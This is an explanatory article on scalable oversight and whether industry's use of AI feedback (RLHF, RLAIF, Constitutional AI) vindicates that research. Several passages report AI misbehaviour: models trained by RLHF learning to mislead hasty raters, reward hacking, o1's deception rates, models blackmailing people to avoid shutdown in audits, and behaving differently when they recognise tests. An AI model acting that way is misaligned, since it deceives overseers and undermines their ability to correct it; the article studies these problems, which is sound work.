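# Does industry's use of AI feedback vindicate scalable oversight research?

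## What scalable oversight and AI feedback are

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge. Researchers look for methods that let a weaker supervisor, usually a person or a smaller model, reliably judge and train a stronger system. AI feedback is a narrower term for the critiques, preferences and scores that a model produces and developers use to train that model or another one. Oversight researchers proposed several kinds of AI feedback, and AI companies now use it routinely. People disagree about how far this use vindicates the research.

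Both subjects are easiest to approach through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the training method behind the success of ChatGPT.

### How training on human preferences works

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a question rather than answer it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the raw Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it produces the name George W. Bush and then continues with Jeb Bush, online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Developers want something shorter and more useful, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. RLHF estimates the formula from people's choices. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the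 process into three steps: feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation.

Collecting feedback usually means collecting comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check, because offices change hands. The rater preferred the second answer. Comparisons suit qualities such as politeness or tone, where no single reply is correct and most people find it much easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one.

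Next the developers fit a reward model, typically a language model whose final layer they have swapped for one that outputs a single number. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

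where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the predicted chance is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because, as Lambert points out, only the difference between scores matters. A reward of 12 means nothing by itself.

Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the correction to the gap between the two scores is nearly three times as large for B.

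In the last step, developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is only an approximation, so without the penalty, training may produce answers that exploit its flaws. This is one form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was supposed to measure.

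No person judges anything during this last step. The developer can run the automatic scorer as often as they like, but its scores depend on the limited set of human comparisons it was built from.

### What human raters cannot supply

Raters are slow, and good ones are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that expert labelling by oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour, and each task can take several hours. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to accept fewer comparisons, worse comparisons or shorter conversations for raters to read. Casper and colleagues add that raters paid per item have a reason to cut corners.

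Raters' haste does more damage once a model is being trained to win their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge whether the outputs were right, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program. RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while the share that was correct barely moved. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after it. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 points. The models had seven billion parameters, far fewer than today's, and the raters had very little time, so the exact figures probably do not carry over, but the direction of the effect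 is worrying.

More time would presumably have fixed some of this, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit. But Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which raters with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They therefore class mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable, meaning that better-run RLHF could reduce them, and mistakes caused by the difficulty of the task as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need something other than RLHF.

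### Cheaper supervision and beyond-human oversight

"Scalable" can refer to solving either of these problems. Cheaper supervision provides more judgments per dollar on tasks that people can judge, while beyond-human oversight provides correct judgments on work that no available person could judge correctly unaided. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the developer could get the right label by finding suitable people and paying them for enough time.

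Almost any fluent speaker can rate the politeness of a customer-service reply in a few seconds, but a developer may want a million ratings. If a model can provide them at a fraction of the price, the developer can still check its work by having people rate a few hundred of the same replies, chosen at random, to estimate how often the model is wrong.

A long research proof is much harder to classify. Even for proofs at university level, *QEDBENCH* (2026) needed more than 1,000 hours of work from 48 graders with doctoral-level training. For research mathematics, Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, describes a contest called First Proof, whose organisers brought paid experts to Harvard for two days of intensive grading. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Experts also disagree. When several graders marked the same answers to 18 research-level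 questions for *IMProofBench* (2025), they agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was wrong, which is what matters in a proof. The benchmark's regular graders know their own problems better and should do better than that.

Now suppose a model grades the proof. Anyone who wants to check the grade has to redo most of the grading, and if the proof is long or hard enough, nobody can. In that case, even an inexpensive grader is useful only if there is some other reason to trust it.

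Computers can check mathematical proofs that people struggle to follow, but they can't do the same for work in most other fields, such as a legal strategy or a plan to make an AI system safe. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill some 60,000 pages and is close to unreadable. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, and the organisation behind Lean confirmed the result the next day.

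The boundary between the two aims also depends on the volume of AI output. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts at once. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the whole enterprise, object that the supply of human attention cannot keep up. A specialist could perhaps judge any one manuscript, but there are too few specialists to judge them all. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, see the same thing happening to code inside AI companies, and expect quantity to overwhelm human oversight well before AI output exceeds expert understanding. Supervision that takes less human labor would therefore address an existing danger, provided that somebody can still establish on a sample that its judgments are right.

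### The agenda since 2016

Research under the name "scalable oversight" begins with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which treats the problem as a shortage of time for evaluation. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants to know how satisfied a user would be after inspecting the result for several hours, but nobody can do that for every training attempt, so the designers rely on quick signals such as visible dirt. The designers know the right objective, or can at least consult someone who does, but it is "too expensive to evaluate frequently".

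Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested training agents that see their true reward on only a small fraction of attempts. One option was to use a model to predict the reward for the rest, which is very nearly the reward model of RLHF. They also wrote that a good method of this kind would probably be useful for reinforcement learning regardless of its value for safety. The founding paper thus predicted commercial usefulness, at least for the easier part of the problem. The idea of supervision as a scarce resource with a budget has since spread to business use. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with companies deploying AI agents, traces the idea to this literature.

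The emphasis then shifted from human effort to safety. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argued that scalable oversight of very advanced AI is a safety problem, since people may be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills" relevant to a task. No such systems existed yet, so they used sandwiching, a method proposed by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, have ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model, and bring in the experts only at the end to mark the result. In a simplified first trial, which used answer keys instead of experts, people who could chat with an unreliable model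 scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

Later surveys keep both meanings. *AI Alignment* (2023) argues that scalable oversight is needed because frequent human evaluation is expensive and, separately, because what AI systems do is complex. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents, which may act faster than a person can review or work outside the reviewer's expertise.

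The main families of methods are these:

- AI critique: a model points out faults in an answer, to help a person or another model judge it.
- AI preference labels: a model picks the better of two answers in place of a human rater, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of 2022. RLHF with this substitution is known as RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback.
- Debate, from 2018: two models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides.
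- Amplification, also from 2018: people split a hard problem into parts that they can supervise, then recombine the results.
- Recursive reward modelling, from the same year: models that people have already trained help them evaluate the next, more capable one.
- Weak-to-strong training: a strong model trains on a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will outperform them.

Whether industry has adopted scalable oversight depends a good deal on which of these definitions is used. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) counts AI-generated feedback as one of three types of scalable oversight and gives Anthropic's use of it as the example, so by that definition industry has adopted it. Bodkin and colleagues, who quote the 2022 definition, find no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Both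 can be true, because a model can supply millions of labels without anyone having shown that it can judge what people cannot.

Use by itself also doesn't establish a gain in safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev drafted with more than 100 contributors, warns that the same techniques could help developers build capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor. It also notes that companies are handing more and more oversight work to AI systems whose alignment nobody has verified. When a company trains a model on another model's judgments, is it saving money on work that its own people could have judged, or supervising work that none of them could?

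## The claim that adoption proves the research pays, and the reply

AI safety researchers have long expected developers to give up some performance, money or time to make a system do what people intend, compared with building an unaligned alternative. They call this loss the alignment tax. If it were high, careless companies would outcompete careful ones. But RLHF, which began as a safety technique, produced models that customers much preferred, and even companies with little interest in safety adopted it. Optimists expect the same of other alignment research, and cite the spread of AI feedback as another example.

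### The optimists' case

Under the most precise definition, alignment taxes and alignment windfalls are both investments that a company expects to help align transformative AI, roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The investment is a tax if it lowers the company's profit over the next 3 to 12 months, and a windfall if it raises it. Suppose a company spends $10 million on training a model to criticise and improve its own answers, and customers pay $15 million more over the following year as a result. If the company also expected the work to help align later systems, the investment is a windfall, with a net gain of $5 million.

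The company can tell from its accounts whether the $15 million came in, but not whether it was right to expect help with later systems. Even if it was wrong about that, the investment would still be a windfall by this definition. Because the window is short, a method that pays for itself only in its third year counts as a tax.

Supporters of the idea point to more than RLHF. A company that sells a research assistant to scientists can have the software break a literature review into small steps that the customer can inspect. Customers who stake their reputations on the result may well pay for that, and it is close to amplification, one of the oversight methods from 2018. Other safety work looks like a pure cost, since an AI agent that gathers resources and influence may earn more in the short run than one trained not to. Companies search for profitable ideas only among those they know about,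 so on this view researchers can make AI safer by finding safety methods that also make money and publicizing them.

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, made a similar argument in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). The alignment tax is the performance a system loses by being aligned, commonly placed on a scale from none to all of it. AE Studio wants to extend the scale below zero, to methods that make a system more capable by making it more aligned. Opinion in the field already leaned that way. In AE Studio's survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive.

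AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which leading developers probably adopted because they could not compete without it. The post quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that this kind of training reduced some abilities in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved larger ones. The rest of the evidence is weaker. AE Studio says that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, improved fourfold on a difficult test of resistance to harmful requests because each step of its reasoning was rewarded. But in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, lists o1 among worrying early reasoning models and mentions its high rates of deception in tests. AE Studio also concedes that RLHF "probably won't scale", so its best example of a profitable safety method does not help with work that people cannot judge.

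Readers of AE Studio's post raised two objections that apply equally to windfalls. The first was that if the company in the example could have earned $30 million by spending the same $10 million on making its model faster, it gave up $15 million by choosing the alignment work, and in that sense paid a tax. The second was that raters in RLHF reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. Had the developer told them to consider only helpfulness, the product might have sold even better. In that case safety still has a cost, but the product's overall profit hides it. AE Studio answered that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between the raw GPT-4 and the version people used, which goes far beyond a reluctance to say rude things.

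In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's superalignment team, expects the pressure for alignment to come from governments and the public rather than customers. Aschenbrenner asks whether anyone would let a company deploy a system that people widely believed had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. In February 2020 hardly anybody seemed to be paying attention to covid, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. Aschenbrenner expects the reaction to artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be just as clumsy and just as strong. Journalists, boards, employees and security officials would block a release unless the developer could convince nearly everyone that the system was safe. Current methods cannot provide that assurance, because people cannot supervise what they don't understand, such as 100,000 lines of complicated code. Unsolved alignment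 would then be the one thing stopping a company from deploying what it has built.

Aschenbrenner points out that alignment would be very valuable even if a barrier arose in only half of possible futures. If a blocked release would cost a company $100 billion and the chance of a block is 50%, a method that reliably removed the block would be worth up to $50 billion. By late 2026 there were signs that safety problems could delay releases. Sales of AI feedback are not evidence for this argument, though, because companies bought it for other reasons, long before anyone blocked a release.

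Some optimists go further and argue that technical progress itself depends on solving oversight. Developers find it very hard to train AI on tasks that people cannot supervise. If they must solve this problem to build AI that improves itself or surpasses people in general, then either they will solve it or AI will stay less capable, and so less dangerous. The argument's weakness is that developers can train an ability without being able to ensure that the model uses it honestly. People often apply what they learned from one task to another, and a model may become superhuman at a task in the same way. A model can also learn from flawed scores. For example, one that sometimes cheats on its programming tests still learns to program. Either route could lead to a superhuman system whose developers cannot tell whether it is following their instructions.

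### What companies have reason to pay for

Critics replied to Aschenbrenner in 2023 that commercial pressure mostly gets rid of failures that customers can see. A chatbot that threatens its users, as Microsoft's Bing did that year, embarrasses its maker at once, but a system that behaves well in every test causes no embarrassment, even if it would act differently given the chance. Companies therefore have good reason to fund RLHF and similar methods, but much less reason to fund work on deception or the most ambitious kinds of oversight. This means the research with the most commercial value least needs outside support. A company that stopped once its product behaved well might also wrongly conclude that the product was safe.

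This answer works better against the argument from windfalls than against Aschenbrenner, because the officials and experts he has in mind could demand stricter tests than customers do. But a lot would then depend on whether they demand the right tests, and on whether governments can regulate the development of AI as well as its release.

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer called plex, restates the dispute in different words. It separates getting today's products to do roughly what people ask from building minds that would stay safe if they became far more capable than people. Work on products suits the skills of AI engineers, gives quick experimental results, makes money right away, and is easier for funders to assess. Plex thinks people mistake progress on product alignment for progress on superintelligence alignment. One reader objected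 that the post gave no reason why current methods should fail on stronger models, since each model might hold the previous one's principles more firmly. Plex accepted that the post had not gone through the methods one by one.

All of this is reasoning about incentives, but Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at what companies had published. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, they searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a large public collection of research papers, for the companies' work on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the category that fit best. The largest category, with 31 papers (39%), was "enhancing human feedback", which covers RLHF, AI feedback, debate and amplification. Research on the inner workings of models came next with 19 papers. They found none in the category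 for controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers.

The category behind the 39% runs from methods that were already in products to methods that needed years of research. The percentage does not show how the papers divide between them, so it doesn't prove that companies invest heavily in oversight, as an optimist might claim. Delaney and colleagues judged debate and amplification too undeveloped to help with deployed systems, and predicted that companies would concentrate on readily usable methods "because pay-offs will be quicker and more likely". They based this prediction on what companies stand to gain in reputation, regulatory compliance and usefulness, and the count of papers could not have tested it. They also had no access to unpublished work, and they deliberately left out the values of companies' staff, who may want to do safety research that brings in nothing.

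Events since then support the prediction only in part. Leike reports that Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research for a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult work without a clear-cut right answer, such as alignment research itself. So at least one company funded ambitious oversight work, but Leike says the team hasn't made much progress and doesn't really know why. The best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, which leaves its techniques little to improve.

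### Whether oversight research is safety research

In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, David Krueger (2023), an academic AI safety researcher, questions whether work of this kind makes AI safer. Oversight researchers commonly justify their work with the example of an "AI CEO", a system that would run a company and make decisions that people could not properly evaluate. Krueger argues that nobody should build one, and that developers should keep to getting AI to safely do simpler tasks that people feel able to judge, unaided or with conventional tools. For anyone who accepts that limit, training AI on harder tasks looks mostly like capability research. Krueger does allow one use for the research, in which a developer would collect one verdict from unaided people and another from people with AI help, and deploy a system only if both found it safe.

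Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of both RLHF and amplification, disagreed in the comments. In Christiano's view, the danger comes from building a system smart enough to be an AI CEO, whatever job people give it. If developers keep making models smarter but train them only on tasks scored by real-world outcomes, they will get systems that are very good at predicting and manipulating whatever the score measures, which invites reward hacking and deception. People in that position would probably want trustworthy AI systems doing complicated work for them. Christiano would support a norm against building such large models, but not a norm against aligning them for complex tasks. Krueger thought the two norms could go together. Developers have since kept building more capable models and using them for complex work, the situation that worried Christiano.

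Another commenter in the thread accepted the optimists' commercial premise but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that if companies need superhuman training methods, they will make developing them a top priority as soon as the problem looks solvable, so safety researchers should work on something that companies will neglect.

Krueger later added an objection that Christiano's answer does not address. Suppose people check model A, then use A to help them check a stronger model B, and then use B to help check C. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction, in which all the models are safe if A is safe and each safe model guarantees the next. Even if every step works perfectly, people can be no more confident in C than they were in A. Krueger thought the induction had no base case, because nobody knew how to build a safe assistant to start from.

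Leike has since proposed a possible base case, a model about as good as human experts at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. Experts could still understand its work, because the subject is their own, and the model would then work out how to align its more capable successors. A commenter replied that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Those mistakes would be spread across hundreds of small decisions about how to structure code or which results look interesting, too many for anyone to check. Even if the model does well on average, the base case therefore also requires that somebody can find the errors all its copies share.

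### Four things that "vindicate" could mean

The two sides are often defending different claims. A person who says that industry has vindicated oversight research might mean any of these:

- AI feedback makes or saves money for the companies that use it.
- Those companies got their methods from oversight research.
- The methods give correct judgments on work that people could not judge unaided.
- Using the methods makes serious harm from AI less likely.

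A company could profit from a method that its own engineers invented, that fails on every task too hard for people, and that makes nobody safer. Besides evidence of profit, we therefore need separate evidence that scalable oversight research produced the method, that it works on such tasks, and that it improves safety.

Adoption is fair evidence that AI feedback pays financially. Companies under heavy competition are unlikely to keep paying for something useless, although they may also do it for their reputation or to satisfy regulators. A company could get better evidence by training the same model with and without AI feedback, on the same budget, and comparing the costs and sales. To answer the objection about opportunity cost, it would also have to estimate what its next-best use of the money would have earned.

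To show that the methods came from oversight research, a historian would look at dates, citations, the careers of the people involved and, if possible, internal documents. This could be difficult because, as Aschenbrenner foresaw, alignment techniques might become trade secrets if they proved valuable enough. Even if the historian could trace the methods to oversight research, it would still be unclear how much later they would have appeared without safety researchers. This is already disputed for RLHF.

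Testing whether a method extends what a supervisor can judge requires a correct answer that the experimenters know and the supervisor doesn't. In sandwiching, experts provide that answer but withhold it until the end. Experimenters can also train a fault into a model on purpose and see whether a supervisor who would miss it unaided can find it with the method's help. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls for more work with such models, known as model organisms, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned, but thinks this proves little about overseeing systems smarter than people, because a person can still read what current models have done and see whether anything is wrong. In Hubinger's view, AI help is useful with long records, but only because there is so much to read. Leike likewise describes current alignment work as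 "on easy mode".

Both described models that are now about a year old, and people can no longer follow everything that newer models produce. Mathematicians can use a conventional proof checker to confirm a proof they cannot read, but that confirmation does not come from AI feedback. Evidence that AI feedback works beyond human competence would have to come from fields without such a checker, where experimenters also find it hardest to get a correct answer.

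There is some evidence of reduced risk, at least for current systems. Leike describes automated audits in which one model tries to get another to misbehave, for instance by threatening to shut it down, and a third model judges the result. Anthropic used the findings to guide its training. Its models improved a good deal between May and November 2025, and one group of failures, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, fell to almost zero. Some of this improvement might exist only during tests, if models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Opus 4.5 and removed a set of training data that had made the model good at recognising tests. The model then recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, so Leike thinks test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement.

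A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee fewer failures in total. Suppose AI feedback halves a model's rate of serious errors from 10 to 5 per million tasks, and the better model attracts enough new users to raise its workload from one billion tasks to four billion. Serious errors then rise from 10,000 to 20,000. The stakes of each task may also rise. An estimate of the method's effect on risk has to include the extra use and capability it brings.

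The claim also needs a comparison with what people would otherwise have done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports Ryan Greenblatt's view that political will for international coordination, together with significant investment in safety work, could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. If the risk depends that much on effort, it matters what a profitable method displaces. Profits from AI feedback could fund further safety research, or a company could conclude from the method's success that it has already done enough.

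A commenter on AE Studio's post distinguished two gaps. The first is the difference in usefulness between AI with alignment work and AI without it, and RLHF suggests that alignment work can make AI more useful. The second is the difference in difficulty between building a safe transformative AI and building a dangerous one. Alignment work could improve every product while the dangerous system remained easier to build. AE Studio agreed that this was possible.

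## AI preference labels in place of human ones

RLAIF follows the same procedure as RLHF, except that a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. Anthropic tried this in 2022 for the part of an assistant's training that dealt with harm, and Google researchers then compared human and AI labels on the same tasks.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) starts with a model that earlier RLHF had made helpful but not careful. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack.

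The researchers then add a fixed instruction to the conversation, asking the model to identify ways in which its last response was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes a critique saying that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. They then instruct it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and it produces a refusal with a warning about legal trouble. The revised answer has the same format as the original, so the researchers can repeat the cycle. They ran it four times for each prompt, each time drawing at random from 16 written principles, which they call a constitution. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, adding ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. They used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the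 rest.

Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when asked for a revision without a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. This stage is therefore good evidence that a model can rewrite a harmful answer, but weak evidence that it can accurately identify what is wrong with one.

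In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked A and B, and chooses between them. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers use the probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two answers as the label, such as 80% for A and 20% for B. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it usually gave one answer a probability close to 100%. In those cases, the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

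The rest of the procedure is RLHF, with a reward model that Anthropic calls a preference model. The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. People also wrote the principles and supplied the feedback used to train the starting model. So the assistant learned without human labels for harm, but it still relied on other human feedback.

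To test whether a model could do the raters' job, Bai and colleagues used 438 pairs of answers and decided for themselves which answer in each pair was better. Models already got well over 90% of the 221 older pairs right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. They compared a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models that answered each comparison as a multiple-choice question. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger language models considerably, but the researchers expected only models bigger than their largest, which had 52 billion parameters, to compete with the preference model.

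For the main evaluation, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) talked to two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The researchers converted these into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistant trained on AI harmlessness labels was less harmful than assistants trained only on human labels.

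The test was not entirely fair to the human labels, though. Anthropic had collected them earlier, under instructions that probably led workers to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The crowdworkers in the new evaluation were told to prefer, among equally harmless replies, the one that explained the assistant's objection. So the assistant trained on human labels was judged by a different standard from the one it had been trained to meet. This shows a practical advantage of written principles, since a developer can change the standard by rewriting a sentence and having the model relabel everything. But it is unclear how much of the gap came from better judgment by the AI.

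Too much training against the preference model also led to a fairly mild and visible form of reward hacking. The assistant became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

### Google's comparison of human and AI labels

Because Anthropic's preference model learned from a mixture of human and AI labels, its results could not show whether AI labels can replace human ones entirely. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task, they took an existing set of answer pairs with human labels and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each one to train a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

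The labelling prompt opens with instructions. The detailed version for summaries defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a guide for human raters would. Some versions then give solved examples. Next come the post and the two summaries, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so that the model's natural continuation is 1 or 2. In the version that worked best for summaries, the model first explains which summary is better, and the researchers add this explanation to the prompt before asking for the choice. Solved examples helped surprisingly little, and with the detailed instructions for summaries, eight examples reduced agreement with human raters from 77% to 70%.

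As at Anthropic, the researchers used the labeller's probabilities for the two choices as the label. But the order of the answers affects the choice. When they swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest version did so in 56%. So they asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the probabilities. If the labeller gives summary X a probability of 0.8 when X comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y.

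The reward model learns from this soft label through a slightly different penalty from the one in ordinary RLHF. If p is its predicted chance that X wins, the penalty is

−0.6 log(p) − 0.4 log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is 0.6. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two scores. A hard label in favour of X would have kept pushing the scores apart, however close the labeller had found the two summaries.

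Lee and colleagues also tried doing without the reward model. A reward model learns from answers that the starting model wrote, and it becomes less reliable as training changes what the answers look like. In direct scoring, the labeller instead grades each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The researchers take the probability P(i) that it assigns to each grade i and compute the average grade,

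s = sum of i × P(i), for i from 1 to 10

before rescaling it to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the labeller puts 50% on a grade of 7, 30% on 8 and 20% on 9. Then s = 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7, and if the rescaling turns 1 into −1 and 10 into 1 along a straight line, the reward is about 0.49.

Human raters compared the results with a baseline, the same small model before reinforcement learning. For harmlessness, they judged each reply separately because many pairs were equally safe. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, so the researchers also estimated the figures for answers of equal length.

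| Measure | AI labels | Human labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the baseline | 71% | 73% | – |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over the baseline | 63% | 64% | – |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% | – |
| Harmless replies | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% | 64% |

The small differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and in direct comparisons raters liked the models trained on human and AI labels equally. On harmlessness, the model trained on AI labels did clearly better. Adjusting for length removes about half of the trained models' advantage over the baseline on summaries, but hardly changes the comparison between human and AI labels.

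One possible explanation is that the small model learned from a much stronger one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, mentions research suggesting that this accounts for many of the reported gains from RLAIF. It can't fully explain Google's results, because summaries from a model trained with a labeller of the same size still beat the baseline 68% of the time. Direct scoring by that small labeller raised this to 74%. In the dialogue task, direct scoring won 66% of comparisons even though the labeller and the starting model were identical.

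Lee and colleagues also report that PaLM 2 Large agreed with human raters on 78% of summary comparisons, while human raters agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time in earlier work. This comparison probably favors the model a little, because the researchers kept only comparisons on which the human rater felt highly confident. Agreement on the dialogue tasks was lower, at 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness with the best prompts.

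### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated the saving from 2023 list prices. A human rater has to read a post and two summaries, which together average 304 words. Google's labelling service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, so each human label would cost about $0.67 (304 / 50 × $0.11).

The estimate for AI labels uses the price of OpenAI's GPT-4. The prompt had 830 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge, at $0.03 per thousand, and the written explanation had 61 tokens at $0.06 per thousand. One pass costs just under $0.03, so the two passes needed to cover both orders cost about $0.06. At these rates, 100,000 labels cost about $67,000 from people or $6,000 from the model. Actual spending from the same year suggests that the model estimate is realistic, as the 100,000 GPT-4 judgments for *JudgeLM* (2023) cost about $4,000.

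The price gap has since widened from a factor of about 11 to more than 100. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with less than $0.01 for an AI label. Lambert's example of an AI labeller is GPT-4o, which is no longer a leading model, and a newer model that reasons at length before choosing would cost more.

Neither calculation includes the cost of training raters, setting up the system or checking the labels. If the developer has people redo 1,000 of the 100,000 AI labels at $1 per label, the check costs more than all the AI labels.

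Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic data at equal budgets instead of equal numbers of labels, since a cheaper label might also teach the model less. They estimated $1.30 for each human example and $0.01 to $0.02 for a synthetic one, in which models wrote both the conversation and the label. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones about helpfulness. They trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on each kind of data, with budgets from $100 to $1,000, and the synthetic data did as well or better in every comparison.

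However, the synthetic data stopped helping after the first few hundred dollars' worth, probably because all of it came from the same small generator and the same judge. Human data kept improving the models. With $13,000 of it, two of the three models overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness, though none did on summaries. A serious limitation is that the researchers used another language model to evaluate the answers, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the model that supplied the labels. To check it, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task themselves. The evaluating model agreed with each of them 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but the check was very small.

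### What ordinary raters can and cannot confirm

In both the Anthropic and the Google study, ordinary raters could do the task, and their judgments decided which model won. Anyone who reads English can tell whether a summary matches a short Reddit post, and most people can recognise advice on breaking into a wifi network. Relying on these raters is a sensible way to test whether a cheaper labeller can replace them, but it can't show that the labeller is good at work they can't judge.

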